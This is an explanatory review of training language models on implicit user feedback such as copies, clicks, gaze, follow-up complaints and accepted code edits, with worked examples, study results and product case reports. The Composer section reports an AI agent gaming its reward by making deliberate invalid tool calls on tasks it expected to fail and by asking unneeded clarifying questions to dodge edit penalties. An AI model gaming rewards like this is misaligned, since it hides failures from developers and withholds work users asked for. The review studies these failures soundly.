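P(good | not copied) = 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23 for factual questions

P(good | not copied) = 0.54 / 0.94 = 0.57 for chat

Statisticians call this problem positive-unlabelled learning, because some examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey by Bekker and Davis, describes similar gaps in other fields, such as surveys in which people under-report something. The simplest methods assume that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. If users copied half of all good answers of every kind, the developer could double the copy rate to get the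 share of good answers, and even the uncorrected copy rates would rank the answers correctly.

A weaker assumption allows the propensity to vary with features in the data, such as the type of question. But *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that modelling becomes impossible if the propensity also depends on something missing from the data. For example, whether someone copies an answer may depend on whether they are writing a report or reading on a phone, and the conversation may not include either fact.

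The gap between factual questions and chat may do less harm in training than the example suggests. A policy controls its answer but not its prompt, so it can't raise its reward by turning a chat into a factual question. The greater danger is that two answers to the same prompt can differ in how easy they are to copy. Suppose a table suits 50% of users and 80% of those users copy it, while a paragraph suits 70% and 40% of those users copy it. The table's copy rate is 40% and the paragraph's is 28%, so a reward model trained on copies would score the table higher even though the paragraph suits more users.

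### ImplicitRM and the four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues at the social media company Xiaohongshu presented ImplicitRM, a method for this problem, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It begins with the product of preference and action (trace = liked × acted), which sorts answers into four groups. Here, "acted" means the user would have copied the answer if it had been good. The table shows how many of the 100 answers in the example above fall into each group.

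| Was the answer good? | Would the user copy a good answer? | Factual questions | Chat | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48 | 6 | Copy |
| Yes | No | 12 | 54 | No copy |
| No | Yes | 32 | 4 | No copy |
| No | No | 8 | 36 | No copy |

Only the first row is visible in the log. The other three look the same, so ImplicitRM estimates how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each. It uses two small neural networks that both take a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer as input. One estimates y, the probability that the answer is good, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user acts.

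Training alternates between estimating the groups and updating the networks. A copied answer certainly belongs to the first group. For an uncopied answer, the chance that it was good but the user did not act is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

With y = 0.6 and t = 0.8, this is 0.23, as calculated above. The preference network then trains towards a target of 1 for copied answers and 0.23, instead of 0, for uncopied ones. The average target is 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.23 = 0.60, which is the true share of good answers. The propensity network trains the same way on the chance that the user acted, which is 0.62 for an uncopied answer. The new estimates of y and t give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats. After training, the developer keeps the preference network as the reward model.

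Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known labels. They converted each label to good or bad, simulated which good answers would leave a trace, and hid the other labels. The naive baseline treated every answer without a trace as bad. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model accounts for, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Naive baseline | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
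|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Older methods, including several for positive-unlabelled learning, also achieved most of the gain over the naive baseline. The advantage was largest when traces were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the naive baseline by about 0.65 when one in ten good answers left a trace, and by 0.10 when nine in ten did. That test measured how well the method recovered GPT-4's ratings, which UltraFeedback uses as its "true" labels.

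The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train policies to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave safe answers 83.8% of the time after training with the naive reward model and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. The best competing method reached 90.6%. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers.

### What the logs cannot separate

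Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they knew every user's true preference. The proof assumes the group probabilities are correct, but the method calculates them from its own estimates of preference and action, and a log contains only the product of the two.

In the example, a copy rate of 48% fits y = 0.6 and t = 0.8, but it fits y = 0.8 and t = 0.6 equally well. With the reversed values, the target for an uncopied answer is 0.62 and the average target is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.80, so the update leaves the wrong estimate unchanged. If both estimates start at 0.5 for each type of prompt, repeated updates bring both to 0.69 for factual questions and 0.24 for chat. Chat replies still look much worse than factual answers, although both are good 60% of the time.

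That calculation treats each type of prompt separately, whereas a neural network shares what it learns across prompts. This can help if preference and propensity follow patterns of a known form. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that both can be recovered if each is a logistic function (a weighted sum of features passed through a sigmoid). ImplicitRM's networks are more flexible, so this proof does not apply to them. They also have the same design and input, and swapping y and t leaves the predicted copy rate unchanged, so we can't tell from the log alone which network has learned preference and which has learned propensity.

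Search engineers face a version of this problem. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a common type of model that adds a score for the rank to a score for the result:

P(click) = sigmoid(rank score + relevance score)

If a result only ever appears at rank 3, adding one point to its relevance score and subtracting one point from the score for rank 3 leaves the model's predicted clicks unchanged. The model can separate relevance from the effect of rank only if the same result appears at several ranks, or if results at different ranks have similar features. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) warns that even a large real dataset may not meet the conditions for recovering relevance from clicks.

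Engineers can measure how a search result's rank affects clicks by moving results around, because rank affects whether people see a result but not what it contains. They generally can't do the same with chat logs, because an answer's wording affects both how good it is and how likely people are to copy it, and rewording it changes both.

A developer can solve this problem by collecting some explicit ratings. If annotators rated 400 randomly chosen chat replies and found that 60% were good, that estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Dividing the 6% copy rate by 60% would then give the 10% propensity. This corrects the average for chat replies, but separate corrections for tables or code blocks within them would take more ratings.

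The simulated traces were also simpler than the problem ImplicitRM is meant to solve. The chance of an action depended only on whether the answer was good, and a single setting fixed the share of good answers that left a trace. A good factual answer and a good chat reply were therefore equally likely to leave one. The tests show that ImplicitRM can cope with missing positive labels, but not that it can correct for users copying some kinds of good answer more than others.

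If every good answer is equally likely to leave a trace, the naive model's scores should be too low but, given enough data, in the right order. Suppose two answers have a 90% and a 50% chance of being good, and half of good answers leave a trace. The naive model would score them at 45% and 25%. Those low scores reduce its R², but it would still rank the two answers correctly. The safety results are stronger evidence of better ordering, because the reinforcement learning algorithm compared several answers to the same prompt. However, these results come from simulated feedback on one dataset.

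### Mouse movements and gaze

People who never copy or rate an answer still scroll through it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this passive behaviour could supply preference labels. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept data from 59 of them. The workers chose unfamiliar topics from Wikipedia and asked a chatbot at least three questions about each. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

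For 695 questions, workers saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict these choices. Its inputs included how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and were more likely to finish it. Mouse movements were most useful for long answers, where workers had to scroll, and gaze was more useful for short ones.

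The best random forest predicted 64.2% of choices, while a small language model given only the text predicted 55.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received no training on these workers' choices, predicted 53.0%. The choices were hard to predict from the text because all the answers came from capable models and few had obvious errors.

The 64.2% figure is probably too high because of how the researchers selected the inputs. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. This gives a fair estimate only if the test part isn't used to build the model. But the researchers first trained a random forest on all the data and kept the 50 inputs it relied on most. Some of those inputs may have been useful only by chance in the comparisons later used for testing.

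Without this selection step, accuracy was 60.7%. Removing unhelpful inputs can improve accuracy, so error may not explain the whole drop. The researchers would have to repeat the selection within each training set to find out. The safer estimate is a gain of about five points over text alone, rather than nine. With 695 comparisons, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so even the smaller gain is uncertain.

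Chang and colleagues next used the predicted choices as labels to train eight language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with the robust form of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. All the random forests below used selected inputs.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy at predicting choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | n/a | 0.11 |
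| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Random forest with gaze but not mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Random forest with mouse but not gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Random forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The paper's main claim is that implicit feedback raised the gain from 0.12 to 0.35. Labels from the model without gaze data gave the 0.35 gain, while labels from the model with 64% accuracy gave 0.19. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.19 could be chance.

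Predictions of the workers' choices also gave better results than the choices themselves, which is odd. The researchers suggest that the predictions helped because they came with confidence levels, which the robust loss could use. But they trained on the workers' own choices with ordinary DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Labels that used both mouse and gaze did better than text-only labels in a human check, but the check covered only 30 prompts for one of the eight models, and the paper reports two different scores for the text-only version.

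Ordinary chatbot use would give weaker evidence than this experiment, because the workers knew they would have to choose between two answers and so had a reason to read both. When the researchers tried to predict a worker's rating of a single answer on a five-point scale, R² was only about 0.05. The method also can't score the new answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning, because a person has to read each answer before the method can label it. A company using the method would have to record how its users move and where they look, which the researchers warn could happen without consent.

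### Who leaves a trace

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Clicks are far more common, but only 47% of sessions in Baidu's search data had one. Some products have fuller records, such as the code editor Cursor, where programmers accept or reject suggestions as they work. By contrast, the heart reactions that Meta has used as labels are optional.

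Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an answer. If 1% of satisfied users give it a thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users give it a thumbs-down, only 57% of the ratings will be positive. Comparing answers by their ratings would still work if these response rates were the same for every answer. But a confidently wrong answer may get fewer thumbs-downs than an honest refusal, because users can miss the error.

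Heavy users can also outweigh everyone else. In the mouse and gaze study, 83 workers took part before the researchers removed unreliable ones, and 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks. If 40% of those 27 preferred short answers, compared with 70% of the others, then 60% of all the workers would prefer short answers, but short answers would win only 46% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to favour long answers.

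A developer can correct for this by giving each user the same total weight, however many labels they supply. Each label from a light user then counts for more, so mistakes in those labels matter more, as with stray clicks at low ranks. Correcting for people who are missing altogether is harder. According to the documentation for the Stanford dataset, Reddit users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. If the developer knows the make-up of the wider population, giving more weight to under-represented groups can help, but only if the members of each group who leave traces have similar preferences to those who don't.

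## Can what users say next in a conversation serve as a label?

A developer can often learn more from a user's next message than from a click or a copy, because the user may say what was wrong with the answer. But users write to get something done, not to grade the model, so a message can be a complaint, a new request, a polite goodbye or several of these at once. Developers use language models to sort these messages. Complaints contain useful information, but researchers disagree about whether training on them works better than asking a stronger model for a fresh answer.

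### From a reply to a label

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only".

A second model reads the conversation and classifies the reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, use five classes: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for clarification, or praises the answer. The reply about water repeats the request, so it counts as negative feedback on the answer before it.

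Some systems only mark the answer as an unpaired bad example, which KTO can use. Others have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint. Here the rewrite would be "YES". It becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair, with "YES, water is wet" as the rejected one.

Users refine or criticize a chatbot's work far more often than they praise it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of these messages, 26.5% refined or criticized an earlier attempt, 40.4% made a new request and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

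Other counts of feedback in WildChat differ widely. Shi and colleagues found it in only 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, manually reviewed 34 of the conversations and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. The count depends largely on whether researchers treat a request such as "add more detail" as criticism of the answer or as a continuation of the task.

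Models also make many mistakes when they apply a given definition of feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in the conversations that Liu and colleagues had read, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. Missing a complaint only reduces the amount of data, but a message wrongly flagged as a complaint can lead to a good answer being labelled bad.

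### Thanks for a failed attempt

Praise can be a misleading label because users sometimes praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues saw this in examples they read, and found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, many of the users who gave such praise were trying to get around the model's safety training.

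People also thank an assistant that has failed. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with simulated users and a very small model that shopped for them online. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts that a separate model, the reader, had judged successful from the users' replies. One user asked for size 6.5 loafers under $60. The shopping model bought nothing, but the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving, and the reader gave this reply the top score.

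In three of five runs, the model collapsed after training on one to three such replies on the first night, and almost stopped buying things. A few mistakes like these probably wouldn't make a larger model trained on thousands of examples collapse, but politeness is a systematic bias, so more data would not remove it.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first decided whether the reply was a clear verdict on the result. The share of polite complaints and give-ups that it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. One of the five runs still collapsed. For two weeks, the other four did almost as well as runs trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had lost most of their gains. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but few.

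A better reader can't help if the user doesn't know what happened. In another test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see the company's database. The reader understood their replies correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

### Turning complaints into pairs

Shi and colleagues looked for complaints for WildFeedback by having GPT-4 check each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. They obtained 20,281 preference pairs from about 149,000 conversations.

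In the water example, GPT-4 would summarize the user's preference as something like "wants a one-word answer". A model would then write the chosen answer with this summary as an extra instruction. Because some users want harmful content, the researchers also instructed the model to keep its answer safe.

The researchers checked the pairs by asking GPT-4 which answer it preferred, with the summary as a checklist. GPT-4 preferred more than 70% of the chosen answers that GPT-4 had written, but only about half of those from smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred an answer written without any knowledge of what the user wanted.

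Training on the GPT-4 version raised the length-corrected win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Most of that gain did not require user feedback, since pairs that GPT-4 both wrote and judged, using prompts from UltraFeedback, raised the rate to 32.5%. For Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback did slightly better (40.6% vs. 39.4%). When Qwen 2 wrote its own answers, the pairs based on user feedback did better (42.6% vs. 38.3%).

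### Predicting the reply

A developer can also use this idea without any real replies. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, score an answer by how likely a language model thinks a user is to praise it rather than criticize it. They wrote ten positive and ten negative replies for each of three qualities: whether the answer shows understanding, is engaging and follows instructions. Examples include "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!". The score for each quality is

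score = average log P(positive reply) − average log P(negative reply)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer, and the final score is the average over the three qualities. Suppose the average log-probability is −9 for the positive replies and −12 for the negative ones after answer A, and −10 and −11 after answer B. A scores 3 and B scores 1, so A becomes the chosen answer.

With Llama 3 8B as the scoring model, the method picked the preferred answer in 66.4% of pairs, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 57.5% with only the negative replies and to 54.7% with only the positive ones. The subtraction probably helps because some prompts and answers make any kind of comment more likely.

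When Llama 3 8B trained on pairs that it had labelled this way, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. Qwen2 7B got slightly worse when trained on its own labels. A conventional reward model, trained on about a million labelled pairs, raised Llama's win rate to 41.4%. The method costs little, but it is a kind of model judge. It relies on the model's predictions of what users will write, so it can't correct the model's errors about what they want.

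### Training on real conversations

Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers that users had criticized, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a persona for each user, a summary of the user's tastes based on earlier conversations. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new replies to them. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may therefore not apply to the Llama answer in the pair.

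OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers on conversations held out from training. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. But the win rate reached 46.3% when the researchers had Llama write new answers without seeing the complaints, so the feedback accounted for less than a third of the gain. Giving the model a persona when it answered widened the gap, to 54.9% with the feedback and 47.3% without it. On AlpacaEval 2, which has no information about individual users, the feedback made almost no difference, with win rates of 35.2% with it and 34.7% without it.

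Much of the improvement came from filtering. The researchers kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it above the original answer, and then removed other low-quality pairs. Without these filters, the gain on the held-out conversations was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. A reward model needs its own preference labels, so the users' messages only supplemented other labels.

Ten people also compared answers from the trained and untrained models, and preferred the trained model's answers 72.6% of the time. That test didn't include the model trained on rewrites made without feedback, so it can't show how much the complaints contributed. In a separate experiment with simulated users, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were given human annotations marking which step of a solution was wrong.

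Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out the classifier, the rewrite and the reward model. Their method gives the model the user's reply and measures how this changes the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, in its earlier answer:

signal = log( P(token, having seen the reply) / P(token, without the reply) )

In the water example, suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60%, which falls to 5% when the model is given the complaint. The signal is −2.5, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 75%, the signal is only 0.07. The model learns to stop after "YES" without needing a complaint first. When a user changes the subject, for instance by asking for 27 × 4 after requesting an email, the probabilities hardly change, so training has little effect on the model.

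The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. The largest gain was for Qwen3 4B, whose win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, although its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. Qwen3 8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the two Olmo 3 models gained less than two points. Qwen3 8B reached only 50.7% when trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, so selecting conversations that contain feedback helps.

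The method cannot distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to manipulate the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. The model can also change quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers suited that user better than the original model's in over 85% of comparisons.

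### What one user wants and what everyone needs

Adapting quickly to one person is useful in a personal assistant but risky in a shared model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. If a developer pairs the original request with a vegan recipe as the chosen answer, the model may learn to give vegan recipes to anyone who asks for pasta.

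Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each message into parts. Some parts state something that every valid answer needs, such as a factual correction. Others ask for an optional change, such as an analogy about kitchens. The rest are unclear or unrelated to the original request. In feedback from real conversations, Qwen3 8B classified 19.4% of the parts as necessary fixes, 42.9% as optional and 37.7% as unusable.

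Their system, SLIFT, trains the model's default behaviour only on the necessary fixes. A separate component learns when an optional change suits a new request, and the model revises its answer only in those cases. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reached 49.6, and DPO on whole rewritten answers lowered the score to 47.8.

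The gains from real conversations were smaller. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B gained about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and only about one point in a comparison with the original logged answers. Real users also gave less useful feedback. A model judged it relevant, specific and actionable in 50.4% of real tasks, compared with 97.0% of simulated ones. Results with simulated users, including those on reasoning and personal taste above, are therefore probably too optimistic.

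### Is a complaint better than a fresh answer?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps when a stronger model is available. For each prompt whose answer drew a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one using the complaint and one from scratch. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, a reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request. This is partly to be expected, since an answer that addresses a complaint may not fit the original request on its own. But the figure was still only 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

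The researchers then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the answers. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written for testing, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both. These are the results for models trained on WildChat conversations:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
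|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to criticized prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did much worse than using fresh answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. They concluded that the feedback was a noisy training signal.

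Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but model judges fail to detect the improvement. To test this on answers with known faults, they took o3's answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. They then had Gemini 3 Flash insert an error in each answer in four different ways: reversing cause and effect, removing an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. One change turned a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

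Gemini also wrote a short complaint explaining how to fix each error. Two models then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public conversations, where the original fault was not known for certain. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint passed the check and the other failed.

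| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the paper's detailed results, Qwen's fix rate for planted errors rose from 49.2% to 80.8%, which is still a large gain and good evidence that a model can use a clear complaint. Human annotators mostly agreed with the fix scores (kappa 0.81). Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, raised Gemini's fix rate by 3.4 points and Qwen's by about 10.

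The results on real complaints are much weaker evidence. The model's fix scores agreed poorly with a human check of 63 examples (kappa of 0.24). The scoring also favoured revisions made with feedback, because it measured whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revising models had read the complaint. A model could pass by following a bad suggestion. The researchers had also removed complaints that seemed too personal to help other users, which left 47.9% of them, so the gains apply to about half of real feedback.

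The claim that judges chose the fixed answer only 34% to 54% of the time on real data also depends on these weak scores, because they determined which answer counted as fixed. Even the results on planted errors are somewhat uncertain. Gemini fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 faulty answers without feedback. If the scorer had wrongly failed just 3% of those, about a quarter of the 205 cases behind the 54.6% figure would be scoring mistakes, in which both answers were correct and the judge could reasonably choose either. The same error rate would affect only about 5% of Qwen's 574 cases, where the judge did much better.

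The judges probably have a problem, but a narrower one than the paper's title suggests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time, so it could detect the errors when little else differed. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, which may have made the remaining error harder to detect.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, so their results can't show that training on complaints works. Their results also don't fully explain those of Liu and colleagues. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, so a general bias against feedback should have lowered the scores on both. A bias that appears mainly on difficult questions could still explain some of the difference.

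Some benchmarks avoid the dispute because they don't need a judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% after it was trained on user replies with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. That is about six more of the 541 prompts, which could be chance. SLIFT raised Ministral's score by 3.8 points, averaged over five runs. Training on the necessary fixes contributed 1.4 of those points, and the component that revises answers contributed the rest.

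## What happened when products were trained on user behaviour?

A company with a popular product can train a model on what its users do, then run an A/B test that gives some users the new model and similar users the old one. Companies have run such tests on code editors, advertising tools and chatbots. Most of these models improved the user behaviour the company measured, but several also learned to raise the measure in ways nobody wanted.

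### Cursor Tab and the price of a bad suggestion

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains this model by reinforcement learning on the suggestions that people accept and reject.

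Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor put the choice into the reward instead. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

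0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward makes no suggestion below that point. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one sets the threshold at t, which lets Cursor choose how often Tab interrupts people. Tab's actual reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

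Labels from code suggestions avoid much of the trouble with chat logs, where a missing copy is hard to interpret. The programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion on the screen within seconds, either by pressing Tab or by carrying on without it. People may still ignore a good suggestion, but a rejection at least shows that it didn't help at that moment.

The labels go out of date quickly, however. Tab learns through a policy gradient method, which varies the model's suggestions at random and adjusts the model in this direction:

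average of [ reward × gradient of log P(suggestion) ]

The gradient is the change to the model that would make a suggestion more likely, so rewarded suggestions become more common and penalized ones rarer. The average has to cover suggestions from the current model. Suppose the model often adds an unwanted bracket, and one update fixes this. The old logs still contain many rejected brackets, so a second update on them would penalize a mistake the model no longer makes. They would also contain little data on the suggestions it has just started to make. Cursor therefore releases each update to users and collects new data before making the next one. The release and data collection take 1.5 to 2 hours.

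The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen by 28%. The basic reward does not depend on whether the accepted code works or whether the programmer deletes it an hour later.

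### Training on the code that users kept

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trains its code completion model on the code programmers leave in their files. When the product makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and just after the cursor, then tracks the text between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes that text as the right answer. By then the programmer may have written far more than one suggestion could cover, so a larger language model trims the text to the next logical piece. Another check removes broken code and passwords, and the completion model learns to imitate the rest.

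The code a user kept and the original suggestion could form a preference pair, but Dong and colleagues train only on the kept code. Imitation doesn't penalize bad suggestions, so they teach the model when not to suggest code by including examples where the right answer is to write nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one empty answer for every ten others. When they included too many empty answers, the model tended not to suggest anything, because writing nothing is an easy pattern to learn.

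Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so part of the gain may reflect fewer or shorter suggestions. Other changes to the product could also have contributed, since these figures compare different months. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the model trained on ordinary data and 37.6% with the new one.

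Programmers sometimes keep code that isn't good, such as a quick workaround they intend to replace. Dong and colleagues expect this to matter more as models improve, because a model could eventually learn from code that is worse than its own first suggestion.

### Two loopholes in Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the Tab approach to Composer in 2026. The company tracks whether Composer's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. In each training cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, updates the model and tests it for obvious regressions before release.

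In A/B tests, Composer's edits survived 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. These gains are modest, and Cursor gave no margins of error.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor had intended Tab to be able to avoid penalties by staying silent, but it gave Composer a similar option by accident when it cleaned the training data. It fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

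The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty on a risky edit by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized Composer for asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, where real users want their work done, than in a simulation, where it just raises the score. That is true only if users' frustration affects the reward. Someone who is asked an unnecessary question may just answer it, leaving the reward unchanged. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a measure separate from the reward.

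Most users respond to an edit within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects user feedback to become rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work. It will also be harder to work out which of the agent's many steps made the result good or bad. Cursor reports that a single attempt by the later Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. For that model, it added training on written feedback about specific parts of an attempt.

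### Adverts trained on clicks

Whether people click on an advert depends on the picture, the audience and the product as well as the words. Meta could isolate the effect of the words because advertisers on Facebook often test several versions of a text while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) collected about 7 million pairs of such texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and labelled the text with the higher click rate in each pair as better.

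The reward model predicted only about 57% of these labels correctly on new pairs. Random variation in clicks explains some of the errors. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge could do no better on such pairs. More data would reduce these random errors, but it wouldn't remove any bias from Meta's system, which adjusts which text it shows as results come in and so may show the two texts to different people.

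The researchers used the reward model to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward because the model tended to write too much. Even so, the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive while the reward kept rising. To decide when to stop training, they tracked the scores of a second reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small sample of texts.

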